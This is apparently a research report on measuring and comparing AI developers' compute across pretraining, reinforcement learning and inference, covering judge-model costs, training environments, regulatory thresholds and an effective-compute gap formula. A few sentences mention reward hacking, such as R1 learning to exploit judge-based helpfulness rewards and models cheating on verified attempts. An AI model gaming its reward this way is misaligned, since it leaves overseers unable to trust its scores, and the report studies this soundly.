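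A judge model is a verifier that reads an attempt and grades it, often against a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain). Suppose the judge has as many active parameters as the model in training, reads an attempt of 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 tokens of its own. By the 2-FLOP rule, scoring takes 2.4 FLOP per parameter for each token of the attempt, compared with 8 for generating the attempt and learning from it, so scoring adds 30 percent to the compute. A judge five times as large would add 150 percent, so a follower that trains a small model with a large judge could use more compute for scoring than for the rest of RL.

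Training compute figures may or may not include the compute used to score a model's outputs. For V3.2, DeepSeek used rule-based scoring on reasoning and agent tasks, and a judge with a separate rubric for each prompt on general tasks. It does not report how much compute the judge used.

### Work without an automatic check

Many kinds of professional work have no equivalent of a software test. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an environment builder describes hiring lawyers from top firms to write a scenario based on a real project, then outline the emails, messages and files it would involve. Someone still has to decide what makes the resulting legal work good. Even in programming, tests show whether code works but not whether another engineer could easily maintain it.

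Experts who can write such standards are expensive. ForkLog reports that about 20 percent of the contractors at Labelbox, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers, earn more than $90 an hour. At that rate, a task that takes ten hours to write and check costs $900 before the vendor's margin. However, Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model. Several interviewees regarded managing and checking as the main limit on how fast the supply of tasks can grow.

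Judge models make it possible to train on this kind of work, but the model being trained can learn to exploit them, as R1 did with its rewards for helpfulness. With a verifier that the model can exploit, a leader cannot turn ten times more chips into ten times more useful training.

### Whether environments widen the gap

One argument that environments favor leaders is that a company with $1 billion to spend on them can buy more tasks than its competitors, hire better experts and pay extra for exclusive access. Followers in China may also have worse suppliers. Nathan Lambert visited most of the country's leading laboratories and reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that researchers there considered the local data industry to be of relatively poor quality. He had heard of American companies spending more than $10 million on single environments, far above the prices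 in Barber and Denain's interviews.

Users are another advantage, because their requests show which tasks matter and where a model fails. SemiAnalysis points out that Google owns products such as Docs and Sheets and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Companies with fewer chips can also have this advantage. Cursor has far less compute than Google but can turn its customers' programming work into training tasks.

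However, environments cost much less than chips, and a company short of chips can still hire people to build environments. Lambert found that Chinese researchers spend a meaningful amount of their own time building them, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house teams to label data. Chinese laboratories also hire from a wider pool. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that Chinese laboratories asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American ones. The averages are 3.4 and 5.5 years if postings that mention no requirement are left out, and the study does not show how many of the new employees build environments. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, from Interconnect, a different newsletter from Lambert's, adds that China's manufacturing and biotechnology industries have many experts who could help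 to design rewards.

Laboratories that are behind can also buy environments from the same companies as the leaders. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge, an American company, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments played a large part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but it offers no direct evidence. Lambert's account of laboratories building environments in-house is evidence against this view, although a laboratory could easily do both.

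Tasks determine how much of each side's RL compute is useful, but none of this evidence shows that they can replace chips. The researchers Lambert met were building their own environments and still said a shortage of Nvidia chips was limiting their progress. To see how tasks affect useful compute, suppose a model stops learning from a task after $2,400 of compute. A leader with $240 million for RL needs 100,000 suitable tasks to use its whole budget, and a follower with $24 million needs 10,000. If the leader has only 50,000 tasks and the follower has enough, the ratio of useful compute falls from 10 to 5. If the leader still has 50,000 but the follower has only 2,000, the follower can use just $4.8 million, and the ratio rises to 25.

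The answer probably depends on the kind of work. In software, mathematics and tool use, a follower can use public projects and automated pipelines to make enough tasks to keep its smaller chip supply busy, which favors a narrower gap. In law, medicine or long office projects, experts have to write both the tasks and the standards, so money and users should help leaders more. The evidence is better for the claim about software, mathematics and tool use, because DeepSeek has described and tested its tasks, while leaders have published almost nothing about theirs.

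### The measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would train four copies of one base model, each with a different combination of RL compute (large or small) and training tasks (a leader's or a follower's). If the follower's tasks produced nearly the same scores as the leader's on unfamiliar professional work at both levels of compute, purchased environments would explain little of the gap. If the follower's tasks did as well with little compute but scores leveled off earlier as compute increased, those tasks would be good enough for a follower today but not for one that obtained more chips.

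Leaders are unlikely to lend out their tasks for this, but simpler figures would help. Developers could report how many tasks they used, how many attempts they made at each, and what share of the groups of attempts gave no signal as training went on. If that share rises faster at leaders than at followers, leaders are running out of suitable tasks and their extra chips are worth less than the compute ratio suggests. Vendors' sales by country would show whether followers depend on their own tasks. Verifiers would also need auditing, because a group with mixed scores looks useful even when the model cheated on the successful attempts.

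## What outsiders can measure of each kind of compute

Developers rarely publish how much compute each training stage used, and DeepSeek's published GPU-hours are the main exception. Outsiders can estimate the pretraining compute of a well-documented model to within a factor of about three, and a large developer's total chip capacity somewhat more closely. They know much less about how the developer divides that capacity among RL, inference and experiments.

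### Two estimates of one pretraining run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the group fills in missing compute figures in its database of AI models. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and training data, analysts can use the 6-FLOP rule. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

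The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and their utilization, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent. Training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, each of which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, that gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two methods agree if utilization was about 35 percent. Epoch AI prefers the first method because it does not require a guess about utilization.

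When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. These estimates are useless for calculating exchange rates because they already assume a relationship between compute and scores, and Epoch AI warns against this use. They can also mislead when a model has had a lot of RL, because the resulting gain in scores would make the training run look larger than it was.

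Epoch AI gives its best estimates of training compute a 90 percent range of a factor of 3 in either direction. The range widens to a factor of 10 for less certain estimates and 31 for speculative ones, such as its figure for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If two estimates each have a range of a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, their ratio has a wider range of about a factor of 5.

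### Why neither method works for RL

To count RL operations, an analyst needs the model's size, the number of rollouts and their average length. Developers of closed models seldom publish any of these, and the length can change greatly during a run. If the analyst can narrow the number of rollouts and their average length only to a tenfold range each, the estimate of RL compute spans a factor of 100.

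Chip-hours are not much better, because chips spend much of an RL run generating text, which uses little of their arithmetic speed. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the chips available in China. For RL, they give 5 to 20 percent in one part of their article and 1 to 10 percent in another. If both ranges are possible, utilization could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, and even an analyst who knew the exact chip-hours could only estimate the compute to within a 20-fold range. Both methods also miss failed runs, unless the developer includes them in its figures.

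Epoch AI's database reflects these difficulties, recording fine-tuning compute for only 260 of 3,731 models, or 7 percent, although some of the others were never fine-tuned.

DeepSeek's figures provide a rare test of an outside estimate. A 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL compute was 20 percent of its base model's pretraining compute. Measured in DeepSeek's published GPU-hours, the share was 3.8 percent. In FLOP, it was probably nearer 0.4 percent, which would make the estimate about 50 times too high. DeepSeek had published the model's weights and much of its method, so estimates for closed models could be further off.

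### Clues from xAI and OpenAI

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the model's RL compute was close to its pretraining compute. It also said it had used ten times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The chart does not show whether the two stages were close in FLOP or in chip time. If chips achieve 40 percent utilization in pretraining and 10 percent in RL, equal chip time means RL used a quarter as many FLOP.

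Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. The estimate starts from what is known about Grok 3 and adds an assumption about how much xAI scaled up, based on public statements that Epoch AI calls vague. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To perform that many 16-bit operations in 246 million hours, the chips would have needed to average 57 percent utilization, which is high even for pretraining. If RL took half of the hours, the true FLOP count was probably lower, unless xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

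An equal split of the hours would give each stage 123 million, about 46 times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 and about 1,200 times as many as it used for R1-Zero's RL. The ratio for the two stages together is 89, which isn't close to the ratio for either stage. The models came out half a year apart, when RL compute was growing very fast, so some of the difference is due to timing.

OpenAI's best-known disclosure is that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, but it did not say how much o1 used. The joint article's guess was that o1's RL used less than a tenth of its base model's pretraining compute. If so, o3's RL compute could have been anywhere from a small fraction of pretraining compute to nearly equal to it. OpenAI and xAI each reported a tenfold increase in RL compute over their own earlier model, so these figures don't show which company used more.

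Outsiders have only an indirect argument about GPT-5's training compute, from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training. With the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training, the developer could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind of post-training.

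This explains why OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't use more. Epoch AI argues that adding RL to a model as large as GPT-4.5, or much more RL to a smaller one, would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for. OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. The argument is plausible, but it is based on OpenAI's incentives rather than a count of tokens or chips. If it is right, the final run used less compute than the previous generation's but produced a more capable model, so a chart of known training runs would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

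### Estimating inference from tokens, prices and revenue

Outsiders can use the 2-FLOP rule to estimate a company's inference compute from the number of tokens it reports processing, but they have to assume a model size. A quadrillion tokens take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 10 billion active parameters and 2 × 10²⁶ with 100 billion. Most companies serve several models and do not publish the mix. Writing a token also takes more chip time than reading one, and a total that combines prompts with answers does not show how many tokens were written and how many were read.

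If a company is not selling at a loss, its price per token is an upper limit on what a token costs to generate. The profit margin is usually unknown and can change without any change in compute.

Revenue is more useful when someone reports the margin too. Epoch AI derived its figure of $2.7 billion for Anthropic's inference in 2025 from $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40 percent, treating the remaining 60 percent as the cost of inference. The estimate depends heavily on the margin, which can quickly go out of date. Anthropic had $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At a 40 percent margin, inference alone would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the whole expense, so either the margin had risen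 or the two figures cover different costs. A margin of 60 percent would leave about 27 percent of the expense for research and training, and a margin of 70 percent would leave about 45 percent.

Revenue also doesn't measure inference that brings in no money, such as the rollouts a company generates for RL and the agents its researchers run. Some inference for a company's models runs on chips it does not control. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft products that ran its models, and did not pay for the chips. Anthropic books all the revenue from similar arrangements and pays for the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each company's accounting, and estimates that this choice may change the totals by 10 to 25 percent.

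The problem is greater for open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. A count of a Chinese developer's own chips can therefore greatly understate how much its models are used, though not how much compute it can use for training, since the developer can't redirect other companies' chips.

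### From electric power to chips

Total capacity is easier to estimate than any single use of it. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into H100-equivalents by weighting each chip by its rated 8-bit speed, which understates how many agents newer chips can run. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of servers and other equipment. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's capacity could therefore power 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales over time and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

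An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods use different data.

Power capacity and cloud spending give different estimates of OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, which would mean OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much. Reported cloud spending implies a ratio of 2.4. The estimates may differ because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of its supply. The memo's figure is also a competitor's estimate.

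Google and Meta pose a different problem, because their AI divisions share chips with advertising, recommendation systems and, at Google, cloud customers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million operational H100-equivalents. If the share were actually a third, the estimate would fall by about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as xAI's total supply at the end of 2025.

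None of these methods shows what the chips were used for. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, which OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could supply in about six days.

### Final runs and research compute

Final training runs use only a small part of companies' R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated that share at three companies. They took R&D spending from press reports about OpenAI and from the IPO documents of MiniMax and Z.ai. They converted the estimated FLOP of each company's released models into dollars, using a range of utilization rates and rental prices.

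| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, but only 15 times as much on final runs. It spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute and 18 times as much on final runs. An analyst who compares only final runs would therefore understate OpenAI's advantage. The figures also cover different periods, which understates the advantage further because OpenAI's spending was growing fast.

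A follower that can skip some of the leader's experiments should have a larger share of its compute left for final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai barely does. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, though Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because they could not remove the research on those models from the total. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide error ranges, so it is weak evidence about followers in general.

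The shares are also measured in dollars, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The final run is the right quantity for exchange rates, because the experiments used to estimate the rates measure how much a training run improves capability. Research compute affects the rates indirectly, when researchers use it to find methods that improve them. GPT-5 probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

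### What compute rules count

Laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny face the same measurement problems. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 executive order by US President Joe Biden, which his successor revoked, set the threshold for its reporting requirements at 10²⁶ FLOP.

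The standard method, which the Biden order followed, adds pretraining and post-training FLOP without weighting them, so a FLOP of RL counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining. RL also performs few FLOP for the chip time it takes, so a developer can spend half of its training time on RL even though RL makes up much less than half of the FLOP counted for legal purposes.

The joint article explains that the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden order did not. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10²⁴ for RL and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate training text. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the European method and 9 × 10²⁴ by the American one, so only the first puts the model above the European threshold. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining.

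Distillation is harder to account for because rules for counting compute typically include only the student's training run and omit the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The rules also omit the training of reward models, and it is unclear how they should treat environments that a model has built, as with Moonshot's Kimi K2.

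Compute thresholds still have advantages, according to the article. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, regulators can audit it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most compute. An error of a factor of two or three may be tolerable when deciding which models to examine, but it is a larger problem when using the same totals to measure how far one developer is ahead of another.

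### What a ratio of ten to one leaves out

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in December 2026 that the five leading US developers have about ten times as much compute as the five leading Chinese ones. Its estimate for the two countries as a whole is closer to eight to one. Both estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent overseas.

Other recent estimates are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly seven to one. The four estimates may share some data, so they can't be treated as independent confirmations.

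Rented chips matter because Chinese companies have been adding capacity abroad. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes one such arrangement in Malaysia. Counting chips by location would leave these out of China's total, even though ByteDance can train and run models on them. If Washington's recent limits on overseas data centers hold, the ratio with rented chips will rise toward the ratio without them.

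A leader with ten times a follower's total compute can have a larger or smaller advantage at any one stage. The RL ratio is the total ratio multiplied by the leader's RL share and divided by the follower's. It is 100 if the leader uses 30 percent of its compute for RL and the follower 3 percent, but only 3 if those shares are 6 and 20 percent. Outsiders cannot rule out either case from published figures, although DeepSeek's increase in RL after R1 makes the most extreme ratios less likely than they were in early 2025.

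### How much the unknown RL ratio matters

Suppose one order of magnitude of RL compute is worth a third of an order of magnitude of pretraining compute, which is close to Ord's estimate. If the leader has 3 times the follower's RL compute, that advantage is equivalent to having 3^(1/3), or 1.4, times as much pretraining compute. If it has 100 times as much RL compute, the equivalent is 100^(1/3), or 4.6. If the leader also has ten times the follower's pretraining compute, its combined advantage is equivalent to between 14 and 46 times as much pretraining compute. Uncertainty about the RL ratio therefore leaves a 3.2-fold range in the estimated gap.

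That is less than the uncertainty in many pretraining estimates. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction spans a ninefold range, all of which carries over into the estimated gap. At an exchange rate of one third, an analyst would often gain more from a better pretraining estimate than from a better RL estimate.

The conclusion depends on the exchange rate. At a rate of one half, the same range of RL ratios changes the gap by a factor of 5.8. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which implies a rate of at least one for the first reasoning models. At a rate of one, the gap would vary by the full factor of 33, and the combined advantage could be anywhere from 30 to 1,000.

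## Calculating one effective-compute gap from several ratios

An analyst who has even a rough ratio for each stage can convert the ratios into one unit and combine them into an effective-compute gap. Here, that gap is the factor by which a follower would have to multiply its pretraining compute, with everything else unchanged, to match the leader on some set of tasks.

### The formula

The simplest version adds up the leader's advantages in orders of magnitude:

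gap = log(pretraining ratio) + *r* × log(RL ratio) + *i* × log(inference ratio per task).

The logarithms are base 10, so a tenfold advantage counts as 1 and a hundredfold advantage as 2. The rate *r* is the number of orders of magnitude of pretraining compute that match one order of magnitude of RL compute, and *i* is the corresponding rate for inference compute. Raising 10 to the power of the gap converts it back to a ratio.

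The examples below use *r* = 1/3 and *i* = 2/3, the same rates as on the invented science exam. Both rates follow from Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, where a 100-fold increase in pretraining matches a 1,000-fold increase in inference or a millionfold increase in RL.

The inference ratio is the number of tokens one developer's model generates per task divided by the number the other's generates. It excludes the number of tasks, which affects how much work a developer can do but not how well its model does any one task. It uses tokens instead of FLOP because a larger model uses more FLOP per token, and the pretraining term already includes the benefit of a larger model.

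### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 10

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for pretraining, 25 for RL and 25 for inference. The follower has 10 units. The table shows four cases, where the third builds on the second and the fourth builds on the third.

| Case | Pretraining ratio | RL ratio | Tokens-per-task ratio | Gap in orders of magnitude | Gap as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
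| Follower copies the leader's split (5 / 2.5 / 2.5) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 21.5 |
| Follower uses 8 / 1.5 / 0.5 instead | 6.25 | 16.7 | 1 | 1.20 | 16 |
| Distillation is also worth ten times more RL | 6.25 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.87 | 7.4 |
| Leader also writes 100 times more tokens per task | 6.25 | 1.67 | 100 | 2.20 | 160 |

In the second case, the follower narrows the gap by moving most of its inference compute into pretraining. It can then complete fewer tasks relative to the leader, which now has 50 times as much inference compute as the follower instead of ten times. If both models need the same compute per token, the leader can complete 50 times as many tasks. If both sides divide extra pretraining compute evenly between model size and data, the leader's model is 2.5 times as large, so the leader can complete only 20 times as many tasks.

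The follower's exact split between pretraining and RL has little effect on the gap. At these rates, the best split of its 9.5 units of training compute is about 7.1 for pretraining and 2.4 for RL, which lowers the gap from 16 to 15.4.

In the third case, the follower trains on a stronger model's outputs, which helps as much as ten times more RL would. This is consistent with Alibaba's experiment on a small Qwen3 model, where distillation beat RL while using a tenth of the GPU-hours. Distillation then divides the gap by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. Even if it made up for the leader's entire advantage in RL, the gap would still be 6.25, because the follower would still have the weaker base model.

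In the last case the leader writes 100 times as many tokens per task, which adds 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 orders of magnitude. The gap rises to 160, far above the ratio of total compute, because the leader uses its inference compute on fewer tasks. It has 50 times as much inference compute as the follower but writes 100 times as many tokens per task, so it completes half as many tasks. The follower could also write 100 times as many tokens per task and bring the gap back to 7.4, but it would then complete a hundredth as many tasks as before.

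### The choice of unit

Suppose the leader has ten times as much of each input as the follower: pretraining compute, RL compute and tokens per task. The formula gives a gap of 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, even though the follower would catch up exactly by multiplying each input by ten.

Both numbers are correct. The follower would need 100 times as much pretraining compute if it increased only pretraining, without more RL or longer answers, but ten times as much of each if it increased pretraining, RL and inference compute together (balanced scaling). Scaling all three tenfold is equivalent to 1 + *r* + *i* orders of magnitude of pretraining, so dividing the gap by that sum gives the gap in orders of magnitude of balanced scaling.

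When both sides' answers are equally long, it makes more sense to scale only pretraining and RL together and divide by 1 + *r*. In these units of balanced training, the first three gaps in the table become 10, 8.0 and 4.5. The first equals the ratio of total compute, as expected when the follower divides its compute in the same proportions as the leader.

Matching 1.20 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, or about 16 times as much, would take about 64 times as many tokens per task or about 4,100 times as much RL compute. A reader who saw these three figures in separate articles could easily think the articles disagreed, although all three describe the same gap between the same leader and follower. A figure for the gap is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies the kind of compute.

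Pretraining units make it easy to combine a gap with compute-equivalent gains, which analysts also measure in pretraining units. Balanced units are better for comparing the result with a headline such as "ten times the compute", and they make the result much less sensitive to the exchange rates.

### How much the rates matter

The next table varies *r* from 0.1 to 1, with equal tokens per task. The last column restates the third column's gap in units of balanced training.

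| *r* | Follower copies the split | Follower uses 8 / 1.5 / 0.5 | With distillation | 8 / 1.5 / 0.5, in balanced units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1/3 | 21.5 | 16 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| 1/2 | 31.6 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

In pretraining units, the gap for the follower that uses 8 / 1.5 / 0.5 ranges from 8 to 104. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues imply values of *r* from 0.25 to about 0.38, which would narrow the range to between 13 and 18, but nobody has confirmed those values for large language models.

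In balanced units, the same gap ranges only from 6.8 to 10.2. A balanced gap is a weighted geometric mean of the stage ratios, so it must lie between the smallest and largest ratios, here 6.25 and 16.7. Most of the apparent uncertainty comes from expressing an RL advantage in pretraining compute, rather than from doubt about which side is ahead or by roughly how much.

The value of *r* also affects what the follower should do. Distillation reduces the gap by only a fifth if *r* is 0.1, but by nine tenths if *r* is 1. If RL is a poor use of compute, the follower gains little by getting its results through distillation. If *r* is above about 0.92, the follower would have done better to copy the leader's split than to cut its RL share.

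In Ord's argument, *r* is half of *i*, so any error in *i* carries over into *r*. Ruiloba Portilla's data on released models are consistent with values of *i* from about 0.43 to 1.25. If *r* stays at half of *i*, the gap of 160 in the last case of the example could be anywhere from 52 to 2,700. A comparison between models with very different output lengths is therefore far less certain than one between models with equal output lengths.

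### Ceilings on RL

The formula counts every tenfold increase in RL compute equally, but the returns shrink as a model approaches its ceiling. Shen and colleagues derive the slope at any point of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL runs. The slope is proportional to the share of the available gain already made multiplied by the share that remains, so it is greatest at the midpoint and close to zero at both ends.

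Suppose that 1.5 units of RL compute take the follower's model to the midpoint of the curve for Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-hour run, and that *r* = 1/3 is correct at that point. The leader's 25 units would take the same model to 99.5 percent of the available gain, while a straight line with the midpoint's slope would put it at an impossible 185 percent. The leader's extra RL is therefore worth only 37 percent of the value calculated with the formula, and the gap falls from 16 to about 9.

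Cheng and colleagues give a rough limit for the straight-line approximation. They prove that, in a simplified mathematical model of RL, both a straight line and an S-curve stay close to the true results over a short stretch of training. The error is below 1 percent if the AI model's chance of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. A leader with 17 times the follower's RL compute may well be outside that range.

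An easy benchmark can make RL look less valuable than it is. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger and longer-trained models already solved nearly everything, so their measured RL slopes were low. An analyst who took *r* from a test that the leader had almost completed would conclude that the leader's RL was worth very little, even if it was still greatly improving performance on harder tasks.

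### Stages that affect each other

Adding separate terms also treats each stage's contribution as independent of the others. In the joint law that Shen and colleagues fitted, however, each order of magnitude of RL compute adds more when there has been more pretraining. The leader in the example has 6.25 times the follower's pretraining compute. If the leader splits this advantage evenly between model size and data, and the chess coefficients apply, an RL slope of 4 points per order of magnitude for the follower becomes about 5 for the leader.

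The leader's RL advantage therefore has no single correct value. At the follower's slope, the 16.7-fold lead is worth 4.9 points, which is what the follower would gain by matching the leader's RL compute while keeping its own base model. At the leader's slope, it is worth about 6.1 points, which is what the leader would lose by cutting its RL compute to the follower's level. A formula with separate terms has to use the same *r* for both calculations.

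The pretraining term has the same weakness as the RL term. In the joint law, the score at a fixed amount of RL rises as the pretrained model's prediction error falls, but part of that error cannot be removed, so the score has an upper limit. Planned inference also affects pretraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* shows that a developer planning many attempts per question should pretrain a smaller model on more data. The last case in the example keeps the leader's model fixed while its tokens per task rise a hundredfold, but a leader that had planned for that increase would have trained a different model.

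The exchange rates are less of a problem when a developer is dividing its own chips between training and inference, because Epoch AI's formula for the best split is valid if the exchange rate holds near the developer's current position. The gap formula is valid only if the rate holds across the whole distance between two developers, which may be one or two orders of magnitude.

### Tasks that longer thinking cannot solve

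A constant *i* would wrongly imply that a large enough increase in inference could close any gap. Suppose a follower's model makes repeated attempts at a set of tasks, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. The model's chance of success per attempt is 50 percent on half of the tasks, 1 percent on another 30 percent of them, and zero on the remaining 20 percent.

| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
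|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 80% |

The first tenfold increase adds 28 points, the second 16, the third 11 and the fourth nothing. No number of attempts can offset the advantage of a leader that solves 85 percent of the tasks, and the formula cannot represent that advantage. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that the gain from making *N* attempts depends mainly on tasks that the model solves about once in *N* attempts.

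Longer answers run into a similar limit, since scores in Ruiloba Portilla's data leveled off as token counts rose.

### Counting the same improvement twice

Multiplying a compute ratio by an efficiency factor for better methods and data is reasonable if the factor covers only improvements that the other terms leave out, but published factors rarely meet this condition. Epoch AI notes that several estimates of yearly progress include some gains from post-training, while its own best guess of tenfold a year is meant to cover all of training.

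If the follower trains its model six months after the leader and benefits from half a year's progress, a factor of about 3.2, the gap of 16 falls to about 5. If the analyst also credits the follower with distillation worth ten times more RL, the gap falls to 2.3. But the yearly estimate may already include what developers gained from distillation, in which case 5 is the better answer. The compute-equivalent gain of about ten for the first reasoning models includes both RL and longer answers, so an analyst who uses it and also adds separate terms for those two would count them twice.

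According to Epoch AI, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach that level of capability but does not make a higher level possible. An ordinary efficiency gain does both. In the example, crediting the follower with about 4,100 times more RL would close the gap, and any larger credit would put it ahead of the leader. If the leader's model is the teacher, the credit should be capped at the point where the follower's model matches it on the tasks in question.

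### Published definitions of effective compute

The term "effective compute" is older than reasoning models, and most definitions express software improvements as an equivalent amount of compute instead of combining pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term to express how much less compute developers needed to train the models of 2018 than they would have needed by scaling up the methods of 2012. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has published models of AI progress, multiplies physical compute by software quality, so one FLOP used with 2025 software might count as ten used with 2020 software.

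*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) divides the gain in effective compute into two parts. Better methods can make a model behave as if it had more parameters or had trained on more data. The study finds that the physical compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. It covers only pretraining, so an analyst could multiply the pretraining ratio by the study's efficiency factor without counting RL twice.

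Zheng and colleagues describe a comparable measure for agents trained entirely by RL, "intrinsic performance", which Hilton and colleagues proposed in 2023. It rates an agent by the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an equally good one. It therefore assumes that compute is divided well between model size and experience, much as a balanced unit assumes that a developer scales the stages together.

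Anthropic has also used effective compute in its safety rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new round of testing for dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last fully tested model. The policy defined a *K*-fold increase as an improvement in a pretrained model, on relevant tasks such as coding and science, equal to the improvement from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*. Anthropic called how to measure effective compute an open research question.

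At the illustrative rates, 64 times more RL or eight times more tokens per task would improve a model as much as four times more pretraining, but neither gain would show up in a measure that tracks pretrained models. Anthropic addressed such gains with a second trigger, six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of this work. Anthropic (2026) has since moved to version 3.1 of the policy, but the 2025 version is still a useful example because Anthropic had all the internal data and still did not combine the stages into one number.

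*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why outsiders would find it even harder. Effective compute depends on a chosen measure of performance, so a statement such as "four times GPT-4" is incomplete without that measure. Prediction error changes smoothly with compute and is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to practical abilities. Benchmarks are closer to practical use, but scores can jump suddenly and developers can game them. Analysts also have to decide whether to test a model before or after fine-tuning and which prompting methods to allow. The paper suggests that a standard basket of benchmarks might eventually make effective compute as useful as GDP per capita, but for now it recommends the measure only for companies' internal use and advises regulators against it.

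The gap formula has all these problems and also requires two exchange rates. Its advantage is that it shows each stage separately, so a reader who disagrees with *r* or *i* can substitute another value and recalculate the result.

### When to report the stages separately

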